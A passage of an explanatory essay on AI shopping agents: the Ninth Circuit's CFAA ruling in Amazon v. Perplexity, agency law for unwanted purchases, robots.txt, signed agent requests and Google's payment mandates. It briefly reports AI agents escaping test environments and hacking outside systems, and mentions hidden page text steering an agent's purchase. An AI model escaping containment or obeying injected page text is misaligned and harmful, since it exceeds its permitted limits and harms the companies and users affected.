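Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the panel read that word as referring to a person or an organisation, which excludes the assistant because the panel considered it a tool. Following *Van Buren*, the panel took access to mean entering a system or part of one. It concluded that the user enters Amazon's systems, and that Perplexity doesn't enter them by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason.

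*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the panel distinguished *Power Ventures* in the same way. The panel worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability, so it applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

The panel limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and to the facts before it, so users don't gain a general right to send agents wherever they like. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. If an agent's browser runs on the developer's servers, a court could more easily find that the developer had accessed the shop's computers, because those servers contact the shop.

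According to a news story on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung had offered another description at the hearing in June, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters Amazon's servers. He said much of the case depended on the proper analogy. The panel's choice is a sensible reading of a criminal law, but it makes the developer's liability depend on a technical detail that may matter little to the shop. Dana's order is the same whether the browser runs on her desk or in a data centre. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at what developers do to help their users. He warns that this could lead to inconsistent decisions and high legal costs.

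Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. This was the latest ruling in the case as of December 2026. The suit continues in the lower court.

Amazon has since shifted its emphasis to contract law. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that passwords go into secure storage and that Muse can't see them.

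The move to contract law puts more of the risk on customers. Amazon can sue a customer who breaks its conditions or close her account, but an agent's developer may never have accepted those conditions. If Dana's supplier bans automated buyers, the August ruling makes a CFAA claim against the developer of her locally run agent unlikely to succeed. The supplier could still cancel the order and close her company's account. The order would be illegitimate because the supplier had refused to deal with an agent, even though it would not be a computer crime.

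### The European inquiry

European officials are addressing unauthorised actions by agents through the duties of AI developers. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that Reuters summarised. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026).

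Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But according to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

The Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. This could help OpenAI, since an internal model that it never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test meets that description once agents attack real companies. That argument has a weakness, because the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition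 well. OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exclusion for models that were already on sale.

### When an unwanted purchase binds the user

A supplier that does accept agents needs to know whether the customer must honour what they order. For human representatives, this depends on agency law, which recognises two main kinds of authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines them roughly as follows:

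- A representative has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to him, that the principal wants him to take the action.
- A representative has apparent authority if the other party reasonably believes he is authorised, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

Suppose Dana sends a human assistant to buy a pump for at most 200 euros, and he orders one for 900. He had no actual authority to spend that much. But if Dana's company had let him place large orders with this supplier before, and never told the supplier about a limit, he probably had apparent authority and the company must pay. Dana's private instruction doesn't affect a supplier who had no way of knowing about it. The supplier could not rely on the assistant's own claim to have permission if nothing from the company supported it.

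An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it isn't an agent in this legal sense. The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction. US laws on electronic transactions also allow programs to form contracts without a person reviewing each one. A court could therefore treat the order as Dana's own act, or adapt the test for apparent authority and ask what her company had led the supplier to believe. The likely outcomes are similar:

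| Order | Does it bind Dana's company? |
|---|---|
| A 180-euro pump that doesn't fit the machine | Probably, because the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake |
| A 900-euro pump, ordered through an account that often places large orders | Probably, if the supplier didn't know about the limit |
| A 900-euro pump, after the supplier received Dana's signed limit of 200 euros | Probably not, because the supplier knew about the limit |
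| A pump that hidden text on the supplier's own page caused the agent to buy | Probably not, because the supplier caused the mistake |
| A pump ordered by an impostor with a stolen token | Usually not, unless the company gave the supplier reason to trust the impostor |

If Dana discovers an unauthorised order and decides to keep the pump, a court may also find that she has ratified the purchase and is bound by it.

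Apparent authority also affects who pays for a disputed card transaction. US law generally limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to 50 dollars, but use by someone with apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. If a customer gives an AI agent her card and the agent buys the wrong thing, the bank could argue that the limit doesn't apply.

Courts have little experience with AI agents, but they have ruled on trades made by simpler programs. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange had caused trading programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court upheld the trades. It considered what the programmer knew when deciding whether one side had known about a mistake, because the program had done exactly what he wrote. That approach is harder to apply to a language model, since neither its developer nor its user chooses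 each response in advance.

### How owners state their conditions

An owner who wants to refuse agents, or admit only some of them, can begin with terms of use. These can include distinctions that are hard to make in software, such as allowing an agent to compare prices for a customer but not for a competitor. They legally bind only people who have agreed to them, and an agent may place an order without anyone having read them.

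Websites can also publish a file called robots.txt, which programs can read automatically. Dana's supplier might publish this one:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /catalogue/
Disallow: /checkout/
```

The asterisk means that the rules apply to every program. The site's owner is asking programs to stay out of the checkout pages, but the file doesn't block them. Under the internet standard for robots.txt, these rules are explicitly not a form of access authorisation. The standard was written for crawlers, which are programs that collect pages in bulk. Developers disagree about whether it should apply to an agent that visits one page for one person. Google, for example, says that its programs generally ignore the file when a user has requested the visit. This fits the tool view, in which the program acts as the user's browser.

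### Signed requests and Visa's protocol

To apply different rules to different agents, the supplier has to tell them apart. A web request normally contains a line naming the program that sent it, but any program can write "Chrome" there. A group at the IETF, Web Bot Auth, is developing a more reliable method based on an existing standard for signing web requests:

1. The agent's developer publishes a public key at a known web address and keeps the matching private key.
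2. The agent's software signs parts of each request, such as the shop's domain and an expiry time, and adds the address of the public key.
3. The shop retrieves the key and checks the signature.
4. The shop applies its own policy. It might let this agent browse but not buy, or refuse it altogether.

Another program can't impersonate the agent without its private key, but it can leave out the signature and pretend to be an ordinary browser. The supplier therefore still needs a way to recognise unsigned requests from programs, and a rule for handling them. The signature also protects only the parts of the request it covers. If it covers the domain but not the order, an intermediary could change "one pump" to "ten pumps" without invalidating the signature.

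Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, adds vetting to these signatures. Visa approves agents and lists their public keys in a directory that shops can consult. In its signed request, the agent states whether it is browsing or paying and includes a one-time value so that the shop can reject copies of the request. The agent can also send payment details and information that helps the shop recognise a returning customer.

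Dana's supplier could then confirm that a Visa-approved agent had recently sent this request to its site, but not that Dana wanted the pump or that no malicious page had influenced the agent.

A website can also give agents different levels of access. In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, Kim and Kim (2026) built a site where users assign their agents high, medium or low trust. An authorisation service issues each agent a temporary session key, valid for two hours at the highest level and five minutes at the lowest. To log in, the agent uses the key to compute an HMAC of a random number from the site. The site then shows the agent only the data the user has allowed for its level.

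Kim and Kim ran five trials for each condition. Agents with the correct key always logged in, and invalid keys and repeated requests for a key always failed. A low-trust agent could read the user's email address but not her phone number. Successful runs averaged 127 to 140 seconds, even without network delays. The system ran on one local host and the purchase was simulated, so the results show that the controls work as designed but not how they would perform on a busy public site. The scheme enforces the user's choices, so a supplier that wanted to exclude certain agents would have to add its own rules.

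### A signed mandate for the pump

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, records the user's permission in signed documents called mandates. If the user is present, she can sign a cart mandate for a particular basket of goods. If she will be away, she signs an intent mandate that describes what the agent may buy. Dana doesn't want to supervise the search, so she uses an intent mandate:

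1. The agent turns her instruction into a draft: one pump for a named machine, at most 200 euros, from an approved supplier, before 17:00.
2. Dana reads the draft and signs it with a key on her phone.
3. The agent finds a pump and sends the mandate to the supplier. The supplier checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the mandate allows purchases from its shop. If the description is too vague, the supplier can require Dana to confirm the product.
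4. The supplier signs a basket with the model, the price of 180 euros and the delivery terms.
5. The agent's software compares the basket with the mandate and requests payment. A separate payment mandate informs the card network and Dana's bank that an agent was involved and that she was not present.
6. The bank checks the payment for fraud and approves or refuses it.

Each party can verify something different:

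| Party | What it can verify | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | The draft matches what she wants | Which pump the agent will choose |
| Supplier | Dana's key signed the mandate, which hasn't expired | Whether her company still allows her to buy pumps |
| Agent's software | The supplier signed this basket, and the price is within the limit | Whether the pump fits, if the supplier's description is wrong |
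| Bank | The payment request is genuine, and an agent was involved | Whether this is the pump Dana meant |

The signed basket is also evidence of the supplier's consent, because the supplier agreed to sell after receiving a mandate showing that an agent was buying. That consent covers the sale itself, but not other things the agent might do on the site, such as copying the whole catalogue. The mandate also helps Dana's company, because a supplier that has received her 200-euro limit can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend 900 euros.

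The strength of that limit depends on how the mandate expresses it. Google's first published format had separate fields for permitted merchants, product codes and the expiry time, but put any price limit in a description in ordinary language. If one party uses a language model to interpret that description, the model could misread the limit. A numerical field would let ordinary code compare the price with the limit. The supplier or the payment firm also has to record that the mandate has been used, since the signature remains valid after the first order.

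The supplier also needs to know whether Dana still has authority to buy for her company. Blackburn and colleagues point out that a genuine signature doesn't prove that the signer still has authority, because an organisation may have changed or withdrawn it. If Dana signed a mandate in the morning and her company removed her right to buy at noon, the mandate would still pass the supplier's signature check. Blackburn and colleagues propose that companies keep a versioned record of who may act for them, which systems would check again for each transaction. The design comes from a company that sells such services, and the supplier would have to trust the records that the buyer's company provides.

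### Who decides which agents to recognise

Signed requests and mandates help shops accept agents, but also make it easier to exclude particular ones. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition with its own AI tools and keep showing users advertisements. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

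Amazon's own complaints partly support the suspicion. Besides raising security concerns, it objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. A shop has an understandable interest in presenting its goods as it likes, but this objection would apply even to a perfectly secure agent that identified itself. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as being about who owns the customer relationship when an agent does the buying.

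Owners also have good reasons to want control. A shop has to deal with disputed orders, stolen accounts and agents that send thousands of requests. If it can identify agents, it can block a faulty one without blocking the rest. Otherwise, it may block everything that behaves like a program, which would exclude careful developers and could also affect people who use accessibility software. Owners could therefore end up admitting more agents under an identification scheme.

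The risk to competition comes mainly from the list of approved agents. Under an open signing standard, any developer can publish a key, but a small developer gains little if shops accept only keys that Visa or a large platform has approved. Owners could reduce this risk by publishing conditions that any agent can meet, such as identifying itself, keeping within a request limit and not storing passwords. A platform would then find it harder to cite security as its reason for refusing a rival's agent that met them.

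The size of the owner matters too. Dana can buy elsewhere if one small pump supplier refuses agents, but when a dominant marketplace admits only its own agent, its customers and the businesses that sell there have much less choice. The Ninth Circuit panel that weighed the injunction against Perplexity concluded that the ban would harm consumer choice, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Competition law is better suited to this problem than the CFAA because it can take a company's market power into account, whereas the CFAA would give a dominant marketplace and a small supplier the same power to exclude agents.

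Amazon is on both sides of the issue. In 2025, it introduced Buy for Me, a feature that buys goods from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. By Hendrickson's principle, those companies should be able to refuse it.
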